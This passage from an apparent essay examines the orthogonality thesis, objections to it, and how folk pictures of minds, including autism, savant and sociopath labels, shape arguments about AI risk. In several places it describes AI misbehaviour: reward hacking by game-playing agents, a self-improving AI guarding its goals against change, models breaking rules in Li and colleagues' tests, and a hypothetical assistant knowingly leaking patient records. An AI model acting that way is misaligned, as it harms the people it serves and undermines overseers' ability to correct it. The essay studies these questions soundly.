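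Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Internalists usually accept that amoralists could exist, meaning people who can explain what morality requires but feel no pull to do it. But they deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" really means it. So if an AI wrote excellent essays on the wrongness of killing and then killed everyone, internalists could conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgment, which Dung notes is "not comforting."

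A realist could answer that an AI unable to make genuine moral judgments would lack an important kind of knowledge, and so would not really be superintelligent. That may be a fair use of "superintelligent", but the AI would be no less dangerous. Bostrom makes a related point about Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Even if his indifference is irrational, the man can be superb at planning, and an AI's power comes from its skill at planning.

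The philosopher Peter Railton more modestly suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. An AI that became generally intelligent would then usually acquire moral sensitivity too, and removing it would damage the AI's other abilities. This argument challenges the warning that good values won't arrive by default, but not the possibility claim. Railton bases it partly on the cognitive problems of people with psychopathy, but in Aharoni's study, prisoners with high psychopathy scores identified moral wrongs as well as other prisoners did. Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns moral ability, whereas the danger comes from an AI that has this ability but doesn't care. If Anyone Builds It makes the same distinction with an AI that could get top marks in an ethics exam but chooses whichever actions will produce the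 largest number of tiny titanium cubes.

Correlations between intelligence and moral behaviour in people can't settle whether intelligence and values are independent. A moral realist can say that a brilliant, callous person hasn't yet reasoned far enough, and a sceptic can attribute the good behaviour of other clever people to their upbringing. Even if an AI discovered moral truths and acted on them, we might not be safe. Häggström points out that if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral AI might replace people with something that produced more of it.

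### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and its conclusion is that such an AI could destroy us. The first premise concerns general intelligence like ours, only greater, while the second, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but that the conclusion doesn't follow.

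They illustrate this with a superintelligent program for the board game Go. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. A program that can think so broadly should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth a human life, since people, who are less intelligent, ask such questions and sometimes change their goals as a result.

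Häggström replies that the machine could ask the question but would use its current goal to answer it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider caring about ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the goal it has. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

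This reply assumes that the AI already has a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes his reasoning a little circular. People often don't seem to have one. He thinks we change our goals because we don't clearly know what we want, whereas a paperclip maximizer would know. That could be true of some AI systems, but it depends on how developers build them, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

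Dung gives a better reason not to rely on the comparison with people. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward separately from making the system good at earning it. Some game-playing programs have become very good at earning points in ways that make no sense as play, such as moving in circles endlessly. Human goals may not be separate from human reasoning in this way, so Dung thinks orthogonality might hold for AI even if it fails for people. It is an open question whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the wide range of skills that a superintelligence would have.

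The human evidence that Müller and Cannon use is also limited. It shows that people revise their goals, but not that more intelligent people revise them in a moral direction. For example, an intelligent person may think carefully about their life and leave a job at a charity to work at a hedge fund.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor takes a middle position with her obliqueness thesis, arguing that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values but does not lead every agent to the same ones. One reason values change is that we express them in concepts, and learning changes our concepts. Someone who thinks that surviving means keeping the same atoms may have to rethink what they want when they learn that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable in physics.

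Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't neatly reveal which part of a mind is belief and which part is value. Imagine that Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. To her, having an umbrella is worth 4 points if it rains, and carrying one costs 3 points if it doesn't. On average she gains half a point by taking it:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

Bob thinks the chance of rain is only 25%, but he hates getting wet and doesn't much mind carrying things. For him the umbrella is worth 8 points if it rains and costs 2 if it doesn't:

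0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5.

If Ann and Bob both take umbrellas, someone who sees only their choices can't tell who cares more about staying dry, because one of them may care less but think rain is more likely. If beliefs change as a mind becomes more intelligent, and we can't cleanly separate beliefs from values, it is hard to be sure that the values have stayed the same.

Studies of people have the same problem. In one-shot games, for example, intelligent players may defect because of how they expect others to play rather than because of what they value.

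Taylor's thesis is a good objection to the independence claim because it predicts that intelligence will affect values. It is much less reassuring about AI, since Taylor does not suggest that the changes will make a mind kind to people. One commenter replied that as long as superintelligent minds can end up with different values, which minds we build matters as much as ever.

### The argument from selection

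*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by lumpenspace, goes further than Taylor. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but argues that such a mind would be unlikely to win among many competing, self-improving AI systems. An AI devoted to paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and would have to resist changes to itself that might make it more effective. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither. Over time, the essay argues, competition would favor minds that mostly want to become more intelligent.

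The essay offers human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for food, status and exploring the next valley, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider and mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Lumpenspace thinks intelligence made these simple drives much more abstract, and would do the same to an AI's goals. But people still like food and status, which lumpenspace concedes by mentioning Las Vegas. Curiosity may also have been broad from the start, in which case intelligence gave people more to explore without changing their curiosity.

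One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that a swarm of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This argument works for ants, which evolve slowly, but less well for software that can change in minutes.

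A more serious objection is that an AI with a narrow goal might gain control before its rivals caught up, and could then prevent any further competition. The essay calls this the crux, and answers that staying in control forever would take a great deal of intelligence. But a paperclip maximizer could become more intelligent to protect its paperclips. Armstrong adds that a self-improving AI would try to keep its goals from changing, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if they changed.

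The essay lists results that would count against it. One is that increasingly capable models keep the exact goals they learned in training even when their picture of the world changes greatly. Another is that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals often beat agents that pursue intelligence. Researchers could test both, at least on a small scale. If the essay is right, the independence claim is false because the most intelligent minds would tend to share a love of intelligence, but that would give us no reason to expect them to care about us.

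### Why autism is poor evidence for either side

Autistic people do about as well on reflection puzzles as non-autistic people of similar ability, and most of their moral judgments are much like other people's. As a group, then, they don't show that a mind can be highly logical and indifferent to morality. One able, callous person would be enough to show that, but a diagnosis of autism doesn't tell us that someone is able or callous.

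In Hu and colleagues' experiment, autistic participants turned down money for a bad cause more often than others did. This doesn't establish the opposite view, that reason leads to morality, because the experiment didn't show that reasoning caused the refusals. A wish for order or a strong dislike of harm would explain them just as well.

Larger studies wouldn't solve the problem. Autistic and non-autistic people share the same evolutionary history, and most grow up in the same families, schools and towns, so a difference between their averages would be evidence about variation among humans, not about what a machine with a different origin would want. Many of the differences researchers have found also concern how easily people work out what others think, which is an ability rather than a final goal. Armstrong includes "the autistic" in a list meant to show how varied human motives are, along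 with firefighters, conceptual artists and foot-fetishists, but two people with an autism diagnosis may want entirely different things from life.

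## How do mistaken pictures of minds enter arguments about AI risk?

People who have never studied how AI works often base their expectations of it on folk models, which are everyday, untested pictures of how some kind of mind works. Two common ones are that clever minds are good, so AI will become kinder as it becomes more capable, and that logical minds are cold, so it will become more ruthless. The evidence on people and machines supports neither as a general rule, but both influence how the public judges AI. Philosophers and AI safety writers also use comparisons with unusual human minds in their arguments.

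### Clever means good

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies of about 3,900 people, mostly British. In one, participants read that experts had rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as extremely high or very low in intelligence. They then rated from 1 to 7 how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be. The high-intelligence descriptions raised morality ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations, as estimated from the test statistics.

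It is reasonable to expect a cleverer AI to know more about right and wrong, so Myers and Everett then separated two meanings of "moral". Moral competence is knowing the norms, predicting which actions will turn out badly and explaining why they are wrong. Moral motivation is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the AI or the man had. On that definition, we can't infer what an AI wants from the fact that it is intelligent.

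Participants inferred moral motivation anyway. The high-intelligence descriptions raised ratings of competence by about 2 standard deviations and ratings of motivation by about 0.9. In another study, people first rated either an AI or a man named Tom, of very low intelligence. They then imagined that a breakthrough in machine learning had made the AI superhumanly intelligent, or that a pill had done the same for Tom. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points for the AI and 0.84 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

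People drew the inference more strongly for the AI, which is odd because there is more reason to expect a link in humans, who depend on one another's cooperation. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural and intuitive for humans but as something a machine would have to work out. But the difference may not be reliable, since people gave about the same answers for the AI and for Tom when asked directly how much the breakthrough would change moral motivation.

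One objection is that a very stupid machine may seem unable to want anything, so making it more intelligent would give it the capacity to care. Two of the pilot studies avoid this problem because the AI started out comparable to current models, and people still expected it to become more moral when only its intelligence increased. The wording is a more serious concern, because some participants read "Given OmegaAI's high intelligence, please answer the following questions", which invites them to infer everything else from its intelligence.

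In the study that asked about change directly, however, people expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (by 0.46). Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes raised the perceived danger of AI, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. So people seem to expect a clever AI to mean well, without being sure that it will be safe.

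People who expect more intelligent models to behave better may often be right about today's models, but for the wrong reason. Larger models' moral judgments tend to be closer to people's, but developers also put a lot of work into training them to behave well. Myers and Everett worry that if people credit intelligence for the good behaviour, they will see less need for the safety work that produces it. The studies measured only ratings of imaginary agents, so they did not test this prediction about politics.

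### Logical means cold

People's views of scientists show the opposite picture. *The Immoral Landscape?* (Rutjens and Heine, 2016) reports ten studies with 2,328 Americans. In seven of them, participants read about a man who had done something wrong, then chose which was more probable: that he was a sports fan, or that he was a sports fan and a scientist. The second can't be more probable, because every sports fan who is a scientist is also a sports fan. People who choose it anyway probably do so because "scientist" fits their picture of someone who would do such a thing. Other participants saw a different group in place of "scientist", such as teachers, lawyers, Christians or Muslims. The table shows the percentage who made the error. Two rows have two figures because Rutjens and Heine ran those stories twice.

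| What the man did | Scientists | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Murdered five homeless people | 35, 30 | 17, 14 |
| Had consensual sex with his sister | 25 | 6 |
| Had sex with a dead animal | 64, 47 | 18, 23 |
| Cheated at cards | 3 | 5 |
| Mocked an obese woman and kicked a dog | 6 | 10 |

Participants could imagine a scientist as a murderer, but they did not associate scientists with everyday cheating or cruelty. In a later study, participants rated scientists as more robot-like (44 against 28 on a 100-point scale) and more lacking in emotion (43 against 27) than regular people, but also more trustworthy (72 against 57). Other participants thought scientists valued knowledge and curiosity above doing the right thing, yet liked them more than any other group they rated. Rutjens and Heine conclude that people see scientists as amoral rather than immoral. This perceived amorality is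 close to indifference to norms, since the imagined scientist knows the rules but is too curious to give them much weight.

Seeming cold is not enough to produce this association. Participants rated lawyers as colder than scientists and about as robotic, but did not strongly associate lawyers with murder or dead animals. People who thought scientists were like robots were only slightly more likely to pick the scientist as the culprit (r = 0.19). Rutjens and Heine also point out that the task may not measure what people think of a typical scientist. People may include both Marie Curie and a lunatic fringe in the category, and think of the fringe when explaining a bizarre crime.

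In a follow-up, *The (im-)moral scientist?*, Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022) tested whether the results depend on how researchers measure morality and which scientists they ask about. According to the University of Amsterdam's *The stereotypical image of a scientist influences trust* (2022), both matter. People might trust scientists at work but not in their private lives, for example, and they see university scientists differently from those in industry.

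People can also distrust someone for calculating about morality. In five studies published in 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people considered someone more moral and trustworthy for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several than for accepting, and trusted those who refused more in games with money. This distrust is partly reasonable, because callous people do accept more sacrifices. But some people accept them because they care about the greater number, and an observer who hears only the answer can't distinguish them from the callous.

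### Do people see autistic people as machines?

The evidence that people see autistic people as "cold and logical" is less consistent than the stereotype's fame suggests. In *Understanding, attitudes and dehumanisation towards autistic individuals*, Cage, Di Monaco and Newell (2018) asked 361 non-autistic people, mostly young women in England, how well 20 traits described autistic and non-autistic people. Ten of the traits, such as curious, friendly and nervous, belong to what psychologists call human nature, and seeing someone as lacking them means seeing that person as machine-like. The other ten, such as polite and conscientious, are supposed to separate people from animals. Participants thought the second set described autistic people less well than non-autistic people, which means they saw autistic people as less than fully human. Ratings on the first set did not differ significantly,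 so on this measure the study did not show that participants saw autistic people as machine-like.

Elderkin and Todd (2026), in *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, showed 527 non-autistic American students 400 pairs of blurry faces and asked which face in each pair looked more like an autistic man, an autistic woman, or a neurotypical (non-autistic) man or woman. A computer combined each student's choices into one face. Another 160 students, who did not know what the faces represented, rated some of them on a 100-point scale from machine-like to human. They rated the faces that represented autistic people about 8 points more machine-like than those that represented neurotypical people.

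When the first group of students rated autistic people directly on the same scale, there was no overall difference, although they rated autistic women as somewhat more machine-like than other women. Elderkin and Todd suggest that the students may have adjusted their stated opinions, while the faces reflected a view they would not admit to or were not aware of. However, a separate group of raters found the faces of autistic people about 14 points more animal-like, so the students who made them do not seem to have had robots particularly in mind, and may have imagined faces that were strange or unattractive more generally. The gap remained after adjusting for how warmly the raters felt towards each face, which suggests that simple dislike is not the whole explanation.

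Elderkin and Todd cite earlier work in which people did openly rate autistic people as more machine-like, including a survey of 404 Koreans and 229 Americans. In *Autism research is in crisis*, Botha and Cage (2022) analysed how autism researchers describe autistic people and found signs of prejudice against disabled people, including comparisons with machines, in about 60% of the accounts.

The same person can hold both folk models, and the wording probably affects which one comes to mind. Myers and Everett mention a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from technology that enhances the human brain, and they suggest that the enhancement may have seemed unnatural. If wording does affect which model comes to mind, two people could react in opposite ways to the same AI because one has heard it described as a brilliant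 assistant and the other as a calculating machine.

### "Autistic" AI

Readers can check an argument that describes AI as a kind of person by replacing the label with a statement of what the system would do and why, then seeing which conclusions still follow. Any conclusion that no longer follows depended on the label's associations and needs its own evidence.

An online post called *Strategic Considerations Regarding Autistic/Literal AI* argues that AI which takes instructions too literally would help attackers more than defenders. If an attacker tells it to take down an enemy's network, it might erase every machine, switch the machines off for five minutes, or release a virus that also hits the attacker. An attacker willing to take that risk can still use it, and even if nine attackers out of ten think it too dangerous, the tenth may not. It is less useful to a defender, because when told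 to protect a network it might guard the building and ignore hackers, or lock everyone out so that nobody can bring in a virus. The post concludes that we should want AI to be less literal, but that this would also make it more capable and so bring self-improving AI closer.

The post calls such AI "autistic", and its author defends the word in a footnote as a choice of clarity over political correctness. A reader commented that the word was not very clarifying and asked whether it just meant that the AI ignores the context of a request. The author replied that it meant taking instructions "a bit too literally". Every step of the argument works just as well with that phrase in place of the label, so the comparison with autistic people adds nothing to it.

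The argument is plausible, but only for some attacks, because a vandal can use a clumsy tool while a spy who wants to copy files unnoticed needs a precise one. Defenders can also try the AI on a copy of their network before they rely on it. The author concedes that PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, was not very literal, and that future AI will probably be no more literal than PaLM. The author also begins the post by inviting readers to consider whether it mistakenly treats AI as human.

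The label makes it harder to see that an AI can understand what the user wants and still do something else. Most of the rule-breaking in Li and colleagues' tests seems to have happened this way. Better language skills would fix literal-mindedness but not this problem. The label also describes autistic people poorly, since replications of the Strange Stories test found only a small average gap in explaining jokes and irony.

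In another online discussion, a commenter used autism to predict whether AI will care about people. The commenter was answering the idea that people understand one another by simulating each other's minds, which makes it natural to want what others want. An AI that learned to simulate people might then come to share their wishes. The commenter thought such an AI would more likely be in "an exaggerated version of the autistic person's position", because it lacks our evolutionary history and would need an explicit model of people. Someone replied that AI had already become good at Go, language and art, which also seemed to require human intuition, and so might become superhumanly good at reading people.

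Without the label, the commenter's claim is that a system that predicts people by explicit reasoning may gain no motive to help them. This worry is reasonable, and researchers could study it in AI systems. The comparison with autistic people doesn't support it, because autistic people who find others hard to read still show concern for them, though somewhat less on average in the pooled studies. The reply doesn't remove the worry either, because an AI that was very good at reading people could use that skill to manipulate them.

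### "Savant" AI

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems "savants" if they far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain that she uses the term to argue against the idea that AI will advance along a single path from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. She had in mind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which surpassed people in several ways but struggled with simple tasks like counting. Schneider warns that AI may catch us off guard if we expect it to behave just like us before it becomes superintelligent.

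Her warning relies only on the claim that an AI's abilities can be uneven in ways that people's usually aren't, so we can't infer its weaknesses from its strengths or the reverse. She could make it without the word "savant", and it would still apply if later models overcame particular weaknesses.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider about the ladder, but they note that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, which replaced the insulting term "idiot savant". They propose "strange intelligence" instead. An intelligence is strange to the extent that it differs from our own, so the term describes a relation between two minds and doesn't diagnose either.

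Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best illustration is a program that labels photographs. A change too slight for a person to notice can make the program badly mislabel a picture. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, though critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, they say a high score on an IQ test may indicate broad ability in a person, because people's abilities tend to go together, but a machine's abilities may not.

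The new term is an improvement, but it does not entirely remove the comparison with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still say that AI systems resemble "nonhuman animals and neuroatypical people" in combining skills and deficits in unfamiliar ways. "Strange" can also sound menacing, just as "savant" can suggest someone innocent and harmless. Neither word is evidence about an AI's goals, because a system with uneven abilities could have almost any goals.

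### "Sociopath" AI

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes uses "sociopath", an everyday word for someone with the traits of psychopathy, to describe AI that searches for whatever actions best achieve its objective. An AI with the objective of making someone happy might drug them by force. Byrnes thinks this kind of search is fine in an AI that plays chess or designs computer chips, but expects it to be disastrous in a superintelligence unless someone finds a way to restrain it.

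His argument still works without the sociopath label, because he describes the mechanism himself. It may even be easier to assess that way. Readers don't need to know anything about human sociopaths to ask whether a powerful AI will get its abilities from search, and whether search will ignore everything its objective leaves out.

The word "sociopath" also suggests traits that the argument doesn't support. People with psychopathy often act on impulse, and some enjoy having power over others. A system that searches thoroughly for the best plan need not do either. Byrnes himself jokes about stretching the word when he asks whether A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, is a ruthless sociopath, since it seems "maniacally obsessed" with its task. A* gives no weight to anyone's feelings, but it is harmless because it can only find routes. An AI's danger depends on both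 what it can do and what it ignores, and "sociopath" describes only what it ignores.

### Are the worriers describing themselves?

Another argument is that people who fear ruthless AI are projecting, or mistaking their own minds for minds in general. Byrnes's essay is written as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who tells him that anyone who thinks ruthlessness is the true nature of intelligence should look in a mirror and ask where their life went wrong. Byrnes wrote these lines himself, so a real critic might put the argument more carefully. Byrnes replies that he has no view about the true nature of intelligence and is talking about how particular algorithms work.

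The charge is that these people formed their belief by introspecting instead of looking at evidence about AI. If that is true, it is a good reason to check whether any step in their argument relies on introspection. But people can reach true beliefs for bad reasons, so it is not a reason to think the conclusion is false. Whether Byrnes's claim about search is true, for example, does not depend on what he is like.

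Psychologists could test the charge of projection by measuring whether people who fear ruthless AI are more callous than people who don't. Hu's experiment counts against a version aimed at autistic people, because the autistic participants turned down money for a bad cause more often than the others did. A person who projected that attitude onto a machine would expect it to have scruples. Optimists can project too. Myers and Everett mention that participants who expected a clever AI to be kind might have been applying a rule of thumb about people to a machine.

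### How the mistakes inflate or hide risk

These arguments go wrong in a few different ways, and each mistake can make AI seem either more or less dangerous than it is.

People easily confuse not understanding with not caring. Suppose an AI assistant at a clinic sends a patient's records to the wrong person. It may have misread the address. In that case clearer instructions or a better model will help, and calling the assistant a sociopath exaggerates the danger. Or it may have known that the recipient had no right to the records and sent them anyway to close the request faster. Clearer instructions will then do little, and calling the assistant literal-minded hides the danger.

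People also treat a group average as a description of every member. They turn a modest difference in questionnaire scores into a claim about "the autistic mind", and they make the same mistake about machines. One model that Li and colleagues tested never broke a rule, while another did so in most runs. Someone who heard only the average and took it as a fact about "AI" would be too suspicious of some models and too trusting of others.

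The remaining mistake is to infer a whole personality from one trait. Participants who heard that OmegaAI was good at achieving its goals also judged it to be fair and to want to help, which would hide risk if its goals were bad. The word "sociopath" can similarly lead people to assume malice. That exaggerates the risk from an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone, but it can also hide risk. Myers and Everett suggest that people mainly see danger where they see a desire to harm. Someone who looks for malice may overlook an AI that destroys a town's water supply to cool its computers.

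### When a comparison is useful

Comparing AI with human minds can still be useful for showing that something is possible. Many people find it hard to imagine a mind that knows what is right and doesn't care, and psychopathy makes the idea easier to grasp. Myers and Everett use it this way to explain how moral competence can exist without moral motivation. The comparison works because they name the one feature they have in mind, and because Aharoni's research on prisoners provides some evidence that people with psychopathy have it. They don't predict that AI will share other psychopathic traits, such as charm or impulsiveness.

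Comparisons can also suggest what to test. Researchers who know that people behave differently when someone is watching might check whether AI models do the same. The comparison would be useful even if they found that the models do not.

A short, familiar label also saves time, but only if readers understand it the same way. The best defence of the "autistic AI" post is that its author wanted to discuss a danger without a long definition, but one reader had to ask what the label meant. The word "literal" is shorter and was already in the title.

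### The cost to autistic people

Labels borrowed from a group of people can also harm that group. Robertson (2024), in *There's Something Missing in Their Brains*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 354 American children. In two of them, children aged 8 to 10 heard about two autistic children with similar characteristics, each from a different group. The researcher described one group as lacking basic human qualities and acting like an animal, and the other more humanely. The participants rated the first group as less human and said that it should be educated and punished differently. The third experiment used language from an award-winning children's book about an autistic character. Children who heard this language rated autistic children as less human than did children who heard a more humane version.

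Robertson's experiments show that descriptions can cause dehumanising attitudes as well as reflect them. We can't tell from them how much harm a blog post about AI does, because the descriptions were harsher than a passing reference to "autistic AI" and the listeners were children.

Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a related effect. When people perceived a humanlike mind in an AI system with social and emotional skills, they came to see human employees as less human. Kim and McGill did not study autistic people, but their result suggests that likening machines to people can change how we see the people.

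Such attitudes matter because autistic people already face considerable prejudice. *Factors underlying differences in knowledge, explicit stigma and implicit biases towards autism* reports that non-autistic people often form bad first impressions of autistic people and are less willing to befriend them. It links stigma to exclusion, bullying and poorer mental and physical health. In *Academic, Activist, or Advocate?* (2021), the autistic researcher Monique Botha describes finding endless dehumanisation in the scientific literature on autism. Botha's definition of dehumanisation includes denying that people have emotional warmth or moral sensibility, as the picture of the cold, logical autistic person does. Botha argues that placing a group outside the moral community makes violence against its members seem more acceptable.
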